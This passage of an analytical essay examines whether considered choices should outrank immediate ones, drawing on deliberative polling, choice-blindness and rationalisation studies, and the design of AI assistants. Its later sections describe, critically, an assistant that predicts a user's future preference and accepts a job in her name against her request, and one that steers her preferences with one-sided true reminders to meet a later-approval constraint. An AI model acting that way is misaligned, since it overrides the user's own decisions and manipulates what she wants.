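Fishkin and colleagues do not think this counts against the opinions people held on the Sunday, when they had just heard both sides. Afterwards people forgot some of what they had heard, went back to their usual friends and news sources, and lived through a bitter election campaign. On this view, the considered opinion is the one to act on, even though it fades.

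Wilson's theory also predicts that people would revert, so the reversion can't show which of the two views is right. Knowing whether participants still remembered the arguments in July would help. New events could also have given them good reasons to change again. Fishkin and colleagues do not report showing people their answers from before and after the weekend and asking which should stand.

Participants did seem to differ from the comparison group in other ways a year later. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the comparison group. If everyone had chosen one of these two candidates, Biden would have had the support of about 64% of participants and 52% of the comparison group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely, and more of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress, though the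 weekend had not covered this. Fishkin and colleagues think the event made people more engaged with politics, and that this affected their votes after their opinions on particular policies had faded.

Such a large effect from one weekend may partly reflect who chose to attend. The organisers recruited from a nationally representative panel, but participants had to agree to spend several days discussing politics with strangers, and people who accept may be more open to persuasion than those who decline. Fishkin and colleagues found no significant difference between participants and the comparison group on five of seven questions about political knowledge, and almost no difference in how people regarded those who strongly disagreed with them. They also used the comparison group to predict each participant's vote from characteristics such as party, income and earlier opinions of both candidates.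 The predictions were accurate for most participants but underestimated support for Biden among people with middling views. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation, although the groups could still have differed in ways the survey did not measure.

People dropped out of both groups between surveys, but the researchers found that the average differences between the groups in standard characteristics, including party, stayed about the same throughout. The participants who kept answering may still have been the ones who enjoyed the weekend most or got the most out of it.

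A sceptic could also attribute the weekend's changes to the moderators or the briefing papers. A moderator can influence a group without giving an opinion, by deciding who speaks next or which remark to follow up. A politically mixed committee checked the papers for balance and accuracy, but someone still had to choose which proposals and arguments to include. Participants moved right on the economy and left on immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy, so the organisers don't seem to have pushed them towards one party on everything. However, Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that the overall direction depends on which issues are on the agenda. The comparison group had no papers, moderators or discussions, so the study cannot separate their effects. Researchers could do so by giving some people only the papers and having different moderators lead groups on the same topics.

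## Whether later approval shows that a choice was better

Patients who use a decision aid later regret their choices about as much as patients who don't. One possible reason is that people rationalise, approving of a choice simply because they made it. If this tendency is strong enough, approval in almost any long follow-up is doubtful evidence that the choice was better, since the pharmacist would praise whichever job she had taken.

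### Why people seem to like what they chose

Psychologists study rationalisation with the free-choice experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. A person rates a set of objects, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. Her rating of the object she chose usually goes up, and her rating of the one she rejected goes down. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with what they have done. On this account, she is uncomfortable because she turned down something attractive, and she feels better if she thinks less of it.

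Chen and Risen pointed out in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the ratings of chosen and rejected items would move apart even if choosing changed nothing. Suppose 100 people each rate a Monet and a Renoir 6 out of 10. Ratings are imprecise, so many people who rate two pictures equally still prefer one. Say half of these people have true ratings of 7 for the Monet and 5 for the Renoir, and the other half have the reverse. Each person chooses the picture she prefers. The second ratings contain errors too, but these average out, so the chosen picture scores 7 on average and the rejected one 5. The gap has grown from 0 to 2 points although nobody's taste has changed. If one person in five accidentally chooses the picture she likes less, the gap is still 1.2 points.

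Adding a comparison group that rates the pictures twice without choosing doesn't solve the problem. Half of that group shift their ratings towards the Monet and half towards the Renoir, so both averages stay at 6. The researcher would need to know which picture each person would have chosen.

Chen and Risen found this out by asking the comparison group to choose at the end. Students ranked 15 art prints and later chose between the two they had ranked seventh and ninth. Half of them made this choice before ranking the prints a second time, and half made it afterwards. The table shows how far apart the two prints moved between the rankings, counting the places that the chosen print rose plus the places that the rejected print fell:

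| | Chose between the two rankings | Chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Choosing can't have caused the movement in the right-hand column, because those students had not yet chosen and did not know which prints they would choose between. In the first experiment, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. In the second, where students knew they would receive the print they chose, the difference was almost statistically significant. On these figures, between half and four-fifths of what earlier researchers would have called rationalisation came from tastes the students already had.

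In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found a mistake in Chen and Risen's general proof, though they could rescue part of it. The experimental results do not depend on the proof. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) complained that researchers were still publishing results from the old design without dealing with the problem Chen and Risen had raised.

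Studies that avoid this problem suggest that some of the effect is real. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 of them, with 2,191 participants in total. Choosing shifted people's preferences by 0.40 standard deviations towards what they had chosen (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that unpublished studies could explain the result. The difference in Chen and Risen's second experiment works out at about 0.38 standard deviations, so they may have seen the same effect in a sample too small to confirm it.

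People may come to like an option more just because they believe they chose it. In an experiment by Tali Sharot and two colleagues, people rated holiday destinations and then chose between pairs that supposedly flashed up too briefly to read. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols, yet people later gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had picked. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* notes that this did not happen when people believed a computer had chosen for them. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) reports that a follow-up found some of these changes up to three years later. Waiting a year to measure approval therefore doesn't guarantee that rationalisation has worn off.

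But people don't come to prefer everything they choose. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, had people make 16 choices between lotteries, one of which they would play for real money. In the first eight choices, the researchers paired certain lotteries with obviously worse ones for some people and with obviously better ones for others, so anyone who wanted more money would choose those lotteries in the first case and reject them in the second. Everyone then chose between the same lotteries and new ones that were neither clearly better nor clearly worse. People who had chosen the lotteries before took them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for people who had rejected them. The main analysis covered the 586 people who had never picked an obviously worse lottery, and including the others made no real difference.

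These first choices involved no sacrifice, so nobody had anything to justify. The pharmacist gives up something she values whichever job she takes, so she has more reason to rationalise her choice than someone who took the better of two lotteries.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson and colleagues also misled people about choices they had really made. Forty people, mostly students, looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected no more than a third of these swaps, even counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed strange. The rest of the time, they explained a choice they had not made. The researchers call this choice blindness.

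When people later saw the same pairs again, they picked the same face as before 93% of the time if there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time if there had been one. The experimenters had decided at random which choices to swap, so the swaps probably caused the difference. The figure was 44% for swaps that people hadn't noticed. But people with weak preferences are probably less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway, so the 57% figure is safer for estimating the effect of a swap.

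The researchers ran a second experiment to test whether people had warmed to the rejected face simply because they had looked at it for longer. They openly handed some people the face they had rejected and asked them to look at it for ten seconds. These people stuck to their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people the experimenter had tricked. Believing that they had chosen a face seems to have mattered more than looking at it.

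Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, describe similar results with other choices. Shoppers often did not notice when they received a different jam from the one they had picked, even when one was cinnamon-apple and the other grapefruit. In an experiment with imaginary gambles, people were as satisfied with choices that the researchers had reversed as with their real ones. Before the 2010 Swedish election, the researchers secretly changed people's answers to a political survey and asked them to justify the new answers. People noticed about 20% of the changes. By the end of the interview, 10% had switched their voting intention from one political bloc to the other, and another 22% had gone from supporting a bloc to undecided. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people who compare AI answers to produce training data also miss such swaps.

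People may notice more than they admit, however. In the first experiment in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between photographs on a computer, which sometimes swapped their choice for the picture they had rejected. They reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later explained the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, people identified most of the others, with few false alarms, bringing the total to 92%. Their pupils also widened after swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time, which suggests surprise. Of the ten people who mentioned no swaps during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

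Johansson and colleagues cite their own eye-tracking study, in which pupils widened only when people reported the swap, so the physical evidence conflicts. If people often notice the swap and play along, someone who defends a swapped choice may not endorse it. Playing along is a less natural explanation of why people later chose the swapped faces again, though someone who had just defended a face might choose it to stay consistent. In the 2025 experiment, people were more likely to speak up when they had been confident in their choice. Rationalisation may likewise be strongest when people had little preference to begin with, whereas the pharmacist would certainly notice if the job she chose were swapped for one she had declined.

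### When a chance to reconsider lowers satisfaction

The students in Gilbert and Ebert's photography study liked their prints less when they could still swap them. But those who knew their choice was final might have chosen more carefully. To rule this out, Gilbert and Ebert had 60 other students rank nine art posters and choose between the two they had ranked third and fourth. The experimenter waited until each student had chosen before saying whether they could exchange the poster during the next month. About half of the students then predicted how they would rank the posters in 15 minutes, while the other 29 waited and ranked them again. Among those 29, students who could not exchange their poster moved it up by 0.7 places on average, while those who could exchange it hardly moved it.

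The two groups chose under the same conditions, so better choices are unlikely to explain the difference. Gilbert and Ebert think that people who are stuck with something look for its good points, while people who can return it keep looking for faults. In the photography study, the gap in liking remained about a week after the deadline for swapping, although it was only marginally significant by then.

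People don't seem to expect this. The students who made predictions thought that being able to exchange a poster would not affect how much they liked it. When the researchers described the poster experiment to another 89 students, 66% said they would rather be in the version that allowed exchanges. That preference may be reasonable, since Gilbert and Ebert accept that a chance to change one's mind is valuable when people know little about an option beforehand, as with a new job.

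A chance to reconsider can therefore lower satisfaction without making the choice worse. Suppose a company lets new staff withdraw during their first month. Some find better jobs, which raises the whole group's average approval a year later by 3 points. But everyone has spent the month looking for faults in the job, which lowers it by 3 points. A researcher who compared them with staff who could not withdraw would find no difference in approval, and might wrongly conclude that the chance to withdraw had done no good. A week to think before giving a final answer may not lower satisfaction in the same way, because the pharmacist can start making the best of her new job as soon as she has signed.

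Satisfaction can also rise for reasons that have little to do with choosing well. In three experiments in *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* (Liu and Liu, 2025), people pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump earned ten points, but the balloon could burst and wipe out that round's points. Before playing, some people described a decision they strongly regretted and imagined how they would feel if they took a risk and lost everything. Others described something routine, such as taking a bus. In the first experiment, with 133 students, those who had thought about regret stopped sooner (after 6.05 pumps on average, against 7.29) and were more satisfied with their choices (4.48 out of 7, against 3.85).

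Thinking about regret may have helped participants choose better, but Liu and Liu do not report which group won more points. People who pump less tend to burst fewer balloons, which could please them even if they win less overall. Someone who has just imagined losing everything may also be relieved by an ordinary result. The researchers measured satisfaction right after the game, so the effect may not have lasted.

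In the third experiment, some people had only three seconds to decide on each pump. Time pressure made no statistically significant difference to satisfaction, but this is weak evidence that time to think doesn't matter. Among people who had thought about regret, those with and without a time limit were about equally satisfied (4.60 and 4.64). Among people who hadn't, those with a time limit were more satisfied than those without one (4.50 against 3.83). With about 40 people in each group, the experiment was too small to establish whether the effect of time pressure depends on having thought about regret.

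### Why approval still carries some information

People don't seem to approve equally of whatever they choose. Levitt estimates that the visitors whom the coin pushed into a major change were happier six months later than they would otherwise have been. Johansson and colleagues' card trick weakened people's original preferences but did not reverse them. When people rated the faces one at a time at the end, they still rated their original choice 0.2 points higher than the face they had rejected, compared with 1.2 points when there had been no swap.

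Rationalisation may shrink a real difference in approval without hiding it. Suppose that, without rationalising, the pharmacist would rate her approval at 70 out of 100 if she took the company job and 50 if she stayed at the hospital. If rationalising closes half the gap between each rating and 100, she would report 85 for the company or 75 for the hospital. The better job still rates higher, but by 10 points instead of 20. If researchers randomly assign people to answer at once or after a week, and both groups rationalise in this way, any gain in approval from better choices will look smaller than it is.

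Approval is misleading when one group rationalises more than the other. Someone who has spent a week on a decision has more effort to justify and more arguments ready, so she may approve more strongly of whichever job she chose. Approval may be weaker, again for either job, among people who can still withdraw.

### A study that could separate the explanations

Researchers could study this question using a choice that matters less than a job. Suppose a city offers 2,000 residents six months of either free gym membership or free Spanish lessons. Everyone reads the same description and makes a first choice. A random half then have a week to think before choosing again. The other half do an unrelated task for a few minutes and then choose again, which shows how often people change their answers without much deliberation. All the memberships and lessons start on the same day.

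If one in five of those who had the week changes their mind, 200 people will have given two different answers. The researchers then hold a draw, which everyone agreed to in advance, and give 100 of them their first choice and 100 their considered choice. Because the draw decides, neither group has much reason to defend the result as its own decision. The researchers do the same for anyone in the other half who gave two different answers.

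Six months later, the researchers ask everyone how much they approve of what they got. They then let everyone try the other activity for two weeks, and offer another six free months of whichever they prefer. They keep this offer secret until the end, because people who knew they could switch might spend the first six months looking for faults. The invented figures below show how many of each 100 might pick their considered choice for the second six months:

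| | Got their first choice | Got their considered choice |
|---|---|---|
| If the week's thought corrected a mistake | 75 | 85 |
| If their old taste returned | 15 | 25 |
| If people come to prefer whatever they have | 20 | 80 |

Some people who missed out on their considered choice might switch to it only because they were still disappointed. The people who changed their answers within a few minutes are a useful comparison, since half of them also missed out on the last thing they asked for. If they switch to it just as often, the week of thought probably isn't why the first group switched.

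The draw would be the hardest part to repeat with more serious decisions, because few people would let chance choose their job or their cancer treatment. Levitt's visitors came close to doing that, but their results may not apply to someone like the pharmacist, who was never stuck. She had a clear answer on Monday and a different one a week later.

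## Whether an assistant can predict and act on a considered choice

Suppose that on Monday night, while her answer is still no, the pharmacist asks an AI assistant to write to the company and turn the job down. Using her messages and calendar, the assistant predicts that she would accept if she thought about the offer for a week. It could do what she asks. It could first offer her time or questions, perhaps by suggesting she leave the email in her drafts until Friday. It could advise her, by telling her that it predicts she will change her mind and why, and then send whatever she decides. Or it could act on its prediction and accept the job in her name.

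The assistant can send the refusal without predicting anything, and offering her time to think requires only that deliberation sometimes helps. Advice is worth giving if the prediction is often right, since she can ignore the advice when the prediction is wrong. Acting on the prediction is much harder to justify, because the assistant has to be right about what she would choose after deliberating, and that choice has to deserve more respect than the one she is making now.

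Few people would want an assistant to accept a job for them, but an assistant can also act on a predicted preference in milder ways. If it searches for flats and leaves out the ones it expects its user to regret, the user may never notice.

### From extrapolated volition to developers' instructions

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He imagines someone choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. She asks for box A because she wrongly guesses that the diamond is there, but in another sense she wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want her volition. He then extends the idea from one missing fact to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". A very powerful AI would act for humanity on these extrapolated wishes, but only where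 people's wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky saw that some extrapolations are safer than others. The woman with the boxes would agree at once if told where the diamond was. Other people might accept their extrapolated wishes only after long argument and new experiences, or end up with quite different wishes depending on how the extrapolation went. He thought an AI should be more cautious in such cases, and that extrapolated wishes should block an action more easily than they prompt one. By this standard, an assistant would need less evidence to hold back the pharmacist's refusal than to accept the job for her.

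Companies that build assistants ask for something more modest. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith ask the company's Claude models to consider what users want from the conversation, the goals behind the request, and their long-term wellbeing, while respecting their right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. Claude should also avoid assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and ask when a request is ambiguous. These instructions support advising the pharmacist and then sending her refusal.

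What people would want after more thought matters most in Askell and Carlsmith's discussion of reliance on Claude, where they accept the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to become a better programmer. Her own words are then the evidence of what she would endorse. In other cases Claude may have to infer it, and then somebody has to decide what counts as reflection. Carlsmith raised that problem with the novel that turns altruists into egoists.

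OpenAI also wants its models to consider people's deeper aims while respecting their instructions. On October 29, 2026, it revised its Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. The company explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is human agency, which OpenAI describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people intend and prefer.

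An assistant that follows this guidance could use what it knows about the pharmacist to interpret an unclear request, but her request is clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. He complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The pharmacist's refusal would be a difficult case, because she means it on Monday but would no longer mean it a week later.

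### How well people and models predict someone else's choice

Doctors often ask relatives what a patient would want when the patient is too ill to say. David Shalowitz and two colleagues combined 16 studies of such predictions in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). In 68% of cases, relatives and other representatives correctly predicted what patients said they would want. They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had already discussed treatment with them. The patients were answering questions about imagined illnesses, so the figure doesn't measure how well anyone could predict what they would choose after living with the illness for a month.

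Researchers have also tried to build "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model matched about 69% of their answers to a large social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their earlier answers. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported that the model was 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

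That division is reasonable if people's answers changed only because they were careless or in a different mood. But someone who thought about a question during those two weeks may have changed her answer for good reasons, and an assistant that extrapolates preferences would need to predict those changes.

Other twins did worse in 19 new studies that Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran in 2025. The researchers gave the models each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions, but the average correlation between a twin's answers and the person's was only about 0.2. Newer models may well do better, but predicting a particular person is harder than predicting the average of a group.

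An assistant also has to decide whether to rely on what people tell it about their preferences or on what they do. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help write. The 16 emails differed in urgency, effort to write, the importance of the person involved, and whether they were routine. Participants preferred help with emails that took more effort, and urgency made no difference on average. Yet participants ranked urgency first when asked what had mattered to them.

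A rule that used people's stated weights for the four features predicted 57.7% of their choices. Equal weights predicted slightly more (58.9%), and weights based on people's behaviour predicted the most (61.3%). Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from what people do rather than from surveys.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Participants gave urgency and effort nearly the same average rank (2.06 and 2.18), so they did not consider effort unimportant. They also seemed to want help with urgent emails more when the emails were routine than when they were new, so urgency may have mattered in ways the average does not show. The best rule beat the survey-based rule on about 27 of the 750 choices, and its weights seem to come from the same choices it was predicting.

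Even if the conclusion is right, learning from behaviour won't necessarily help an assistant predict considered choices. If the pharmacist has turned down every opportunity within an hour of hearing about it, a model that learns from her record will become very good at predicting that she will say no on Monday night, but not necessarily what she would choose after thinking for longer.

### A study of judgements made after reflection

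*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) came closer to predicting considered judgements. In the study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled apple picker was behaving respectfully towards others on a small simulated farm, and another nine decided whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

Each person first commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features the person was paying attention to and suggested others that might matter. The person explained why these did or didn't matter, and could revise the earlier comments. After discussing more examples that the model was unsure about, each person judged 50 new cases. A model given the whole conversation predicted these judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than a similar model given people's comments on examples but no reflective dialogue.

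Nobody judged the 50 cases before the conversation, so the study can't show whether reflecting changed anyone's mind. The conversation may have improved the predictions simply by telling the model more about each person. The model also made its predictions after the person had finished reflecting and explained the results. An assistant acting on an extrapolated preference would have to predict on Monday what the pharmacist will think a week later, without hearing her reasoning in between.

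No published study seems to have tested whether an assistant can predict and act on a person's considered choice. Researchers could test this by adding one step to the experiment in which a city offers its residents gym membership or Spanish lessons. Before the week of thought begins, an assistant would predict which residents will change their minds, and the researchers would keep its predictions secret until everyone had chosen again.

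### Why a fairly accurate assistant may override the wrong people

Suppose 100 people each ask an assistant to do something, and 20 of them would change their minds after a week's thought. The assistant predicts correctly for 80% of those who would change and 80% of those who would not:

| | Would change their minds | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant predicts a change | 16 | 16 | 32 |
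| Assistant predicts no change | 4 | 64 | 68 |

If the assistant acts on every change it predicts, it overrides 32 people, and half of these overrides are wrong. This happens despite its 80% accuracy because four times as many people would keep their choice as would change it. A low error rate in the larger group therefore produces as many false predictions of change as a high success rate in the smaller group produces correct ones.

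Overriding doesn't even raise the number of people who get their considered choice. That number is 80 whether the assistant does what everyone asks or acts on its predictions. If it acts on its predictions, the 80 are the 64 people it rightly left alone and the 16 it rightly overrode, but another 16 people get something they neither asked for nor would have come to want.

The share of overrides that are right depends on how many people would change their minds as well as on the assistant's accuracy. If *c* is the share who would change and *a* is the assistant's accuracy in both groups, the share is:

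*ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*))

The table uses relatives' 68% as one of the accuracy figures, although relatives were predicting preferences, not changes of mind:

| Share who would change their minds | 68% accurate | 80% accurate | 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% of overrides right | 17% | 50% |
| 20% | 35% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 68% | 80% | 95% |

At most 5% of the women Roberts and colleagues followed in Utah moved away from the preference they first stated. At that rate, an assistant would need to be 95% accurate for even half of its overrides to be right. In the experiment by Imas and colleagues, an hour's wait changed at least a quarter of choices, so an assistant could be less accurate and still get half of its overrides right, but those choices were about when to count zeros.

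The number of correct predictions is a poor guide to whether an assistant should override anyone. In the example with 100 people, an assistant that always predicted "no change" would also predict 80 of them correctly, without knowing anything about them. Researchers who test extrapolated preferences should therefore report how often a predicted change of mind comes true.

The same imperfect assistant could be much more useful if it used its predictions to decide who should get extra time. Suppose it offers extra time only to the 32 people it expects to change their minds, and all of them use it to think again. Sixteen change their minds, and the other 16 confirm their first choice. Now 96 people get their considered choice, and 16 are delayed unnecessarily. Offering everyone extra time would get all 100 people their considered choice but delay 80 of them unnecessarily.

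These figures assume that the offer itself doesn't influence anyone, but people may take it as a hint that they have chosen badly. If that led a quarter of the 16 who would otherwise have kept their choice to change it, the total would fall from 96 to 92. That is still better than overriding people, and anyone who regrets the change at least made the decision herself.

An assistant could also override people only when it is very confident. If it acts only when it is 95% sure, and is right in 95% of those cases, few of its overrides will be wrong, but it may rarely override anyone. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on how serious the remaining mistakes would be. Holding an email for an hour is easy to undo, but accepting a job offer may mean the person loses their current job.

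### Training assistants on what people think later

Developers can also train assistants to serve people's considered choices without overriding anyone. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. But people usually rate an answer before they know how well it will work. If an assistant assures the pharmacist that the company's hours are short, she may rate the answer highly on Monday and regret the rating in March. Training on Monday's rating would reward the assistant for reassuring her.

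In *RLHS* (2025), Liang and colleagues tried to correct this by giving evaluators a simulated account of what happened next before they rated the answer. They tested the method in three simulations of an AI advising a customer and in experiments with people. Assistants trained this way served users' interests significantly better than those trained on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied.

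This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but ratings made with hindsight are a limited guide to considered choices. The evaluators learned about outcomes from a simulation, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may miss complicated long-term consequences. The pharmacist could probably learn from a simulation that the commute takes ninety minutes on a bad day, but not whether she would come to love running large projects. Like regret, these ratings also depend partly on luck.

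Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked people about real conversations instead of simulated ones. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on practical subjects such as homework, shopping or travel. If they later opened an email that seemed to concern the same matter, the extension asked them to rate the conversation again. Over two weeks, it collected both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart:

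| | Ratings that went up | Ratings that went down |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

When people changed their ratings, they usually became more critical. In interviews, some explained why. One participant, fully confident in what ChatGPT had told her, emailed colleagues about a workplace policy and then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another discussed a school project with a model, then read several papers and raised his rating of the model's accuracy.

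Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). With five measures, there is about a one in five chance that at least one would have a p-value this low if nothing had changed. The test results also suggest that a few participants account for much of the pattern. All 29 changes in clarity were downward, yet the result was not significant (p = 0.068). The test gives this p-value when only four values differ. The researchers probably averaged each participant's ratings before comparing them, in which case only four of the eight people changed their view of clarity.

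The study also had no comparison group that rated conversations again without having used the advice. Being asked twice may itself make people more critical. One participant said the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the model agreed with her, which made her more sceptical. Her scepticism may have been an improvement, but it came from the study's questions rather than from how the advice turned out.

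These people were also judging the assistant's answers rather than their own decisions. The participant with the outdated policy trusted ChatGPT less, but we don't know whether anyone regretted a trip or a purchase. Gebreegziabher and colleagues claim only that a single rating misses the change, not that the later rating is correct.

Data from many more conversations suggest a similar gap between immediate approval and later regret. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used an AI classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by writing a complete message for the user to send to a partner. Severe cases were rare, but users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with potential for distortion. Ratings were lower than usual where users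 seemed to have already acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgements, often with signs of regret.

The study compared different conversations and did not follow the same people over time, so it can't show how many satisfied users later changed their minds. It also missed anyone who regretted taking the advice but never told Claude. Users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs continued to rate their conversations favourably, so even a later rating may not reveal a problem the person hasn't discovered.

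### Recommending a choice or helping someone reason about it

An assistant that advises the pharmacist could recommend a job, or it could respond to her own reasons. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, a study of 21 people, most of them experienced investors. Participants used imaginary money to build a portfolio from 31 investment funds for a cautious 40-year-old. They then revised it at two simulated later dates, with a different assistant each time.

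One assistant recommended funds to buy or sell. The other asked participants to write out their plan and the reasons for it, and returned the text with comments on risks and gaps, mostly without recommending particular funds. After each decision, participants saw how their portfolio had done over the next two years:

| | Assistant recommended funds | Assistant commented on people's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
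| Felt well informed | 71% | 71% |
| Felt confident before seeing the results | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |
| Average time on the decision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The recommendations made people more confident when they decided but left fewer of them satisfied afterwards. A developer who measured only confidence would have picked the assistant that did worse on satisfaction.

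The study was small, and the gap in satisfaction was 14 people against nine. Reicherts and colleagues treat the study as exploratory and did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Satisfaction also depended on fund prices that the researchers had made up. Participants were investing for an imaginary person, so they could judge whether they had done the task well, but not whether they would want to live with the choice. They were evenly split on which assistant they preferred overall.

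People who wrote a plan may also have been more satisfied because they had put more work into it, a form of rationalisation. Wilson's poster study might suggest the opposite, since his students were less satisfied after writing out their reasons. The results may differ because the merits of an investment fund, like those of a can opener, are fairly easy to put into words.

When people used the assistant that commented on their reasoning, 23% of the trades they made were not in their written plan. When they used the assistant that recommended trades, 45% of their trades followed its recommendations. The higher figure doesn't show that recommendations changed more choices, because people might have made some of those trades anyway, and only the written plans recorded a first choice to compare with the final one.

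Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecti-Mate*, studied an assistant that only asks questions. They recruited 128 people facing a big life decision. Everyone first wrote down their thoughts without help, then talked to one of two assistants for at least ten turns. Both assistants used the same language model and aimed to broaden and deepen people's thinking. One also tracked whether each person had written about feelings and values, outside circumstances, or past experience, and asked about whatever they had neglected.

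People who used the assistant with the record combined more kinds of consideration in their writing and felt better supported. With the other assistant, people's reflections became more alike and mostly used the language of reasoning. If that language reflects how they were thinking, an assistant that simply tries to deepen people's thinking may draw them towards whatever is easiest to reason about. Wilson thinks this is what leads people away from what they like.

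Nobody made a decision during the study, so it can't show whether either assistant changed what people chose or whether they later endorsed their choices. It does suggest that two assistants with the same stated aim can lead people through different kinds of reflection.

### Making later approval a limit on what an assistant may do

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that people form preferences partly through using technology. An assistant that talks to someone every day will affect what she wants, so developers can't simply tell it to satisfy her preferences as if they were fixed. Kanwal and Tran propose that an assistant should try to improve a person's wellbeing while obeying several constraints, one of which is reflective endorsement.

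To apply it, we would ask how dissatisfied the person is with everything that has happened, judging by the preferences she has at the end of some period. In symbols,

*D*(*τ*; *θ*<sub>T</sub>) ≤ *ε*

where *τ* is the whole course of events, *θ*<sub>T</sub> is what she wants at the final time *T*, and *ε* is the most dissatisfaction that the developers will allow. Dissatisfaction is high if she would then prefer an alternative that had been readily available.

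Suppose the score runs from 0 to 100 and the limit is 20. An assistant that accepted the job for the pharmacist would have broken the rule if her score was 60 a year later. Plans that would leave her score at 15 or at 5 are equally acceptable under the rule, so the assistant has to choose between them on other grounds. It therefore has less reason to seek approval than it would if approval were the goal.

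The result can depend on when the period ends. The pharmacist might be miserable after three months at the company, content after a year, and sorry after ten years that she left her patients. Kanwal and Tran recognise this and mention averaging over a longer period as an alternative, but someone would still have to decide how much each date should count.

A more serious objection is that the assistant can influence the preferences by which she judges it. Suppose it accepts the job, then spends the year sending her accurate articles about the company's successes and truthfully reminding her how tired she used to be at the hospital. By December this has made her glad about the job, and her dissatisfaction is 5. The assistant has met the constraint by changing her preferences instead of by choosing well for her.

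Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate limit on influence. They compare the person's preferences with what they would have been under a baseline, such as an assistant that intervenes as little as possible. Suppose we could measure the weight the pharmacist gives to salary on a scale from 0 to 100. Over three months, it would have been 51, 52 and 53 under the baseline, but with the assistant it is 55, 60 and 65. The gaps are 4, 8 and 12, which add up to 24. If the developers allow a total of 20, the assistant has exceeded the limit. They could also limit the gap in any one month.

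The pharmacist lives through only one version of the year, so nobody can observe her baseline preferences. Researchers might estimate them by randomly assigning different assistants to many people, but this would give an average rather than the path she would have taken. The limit also treats all influence alike. If the assistant helps her find out what the job is like, her preferences may move as far as if it had flattered her into taking it.

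Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints partly addresses this by forbidding an assistant from increasing a person's factual errors where they affect what she wants. That would rule out false claims about the hours, but it would not clearly prevent the assistant from giving true but one-sided reminders, or from choosing whether to describe the commute as ninety minutes a day or 330 hours a year.

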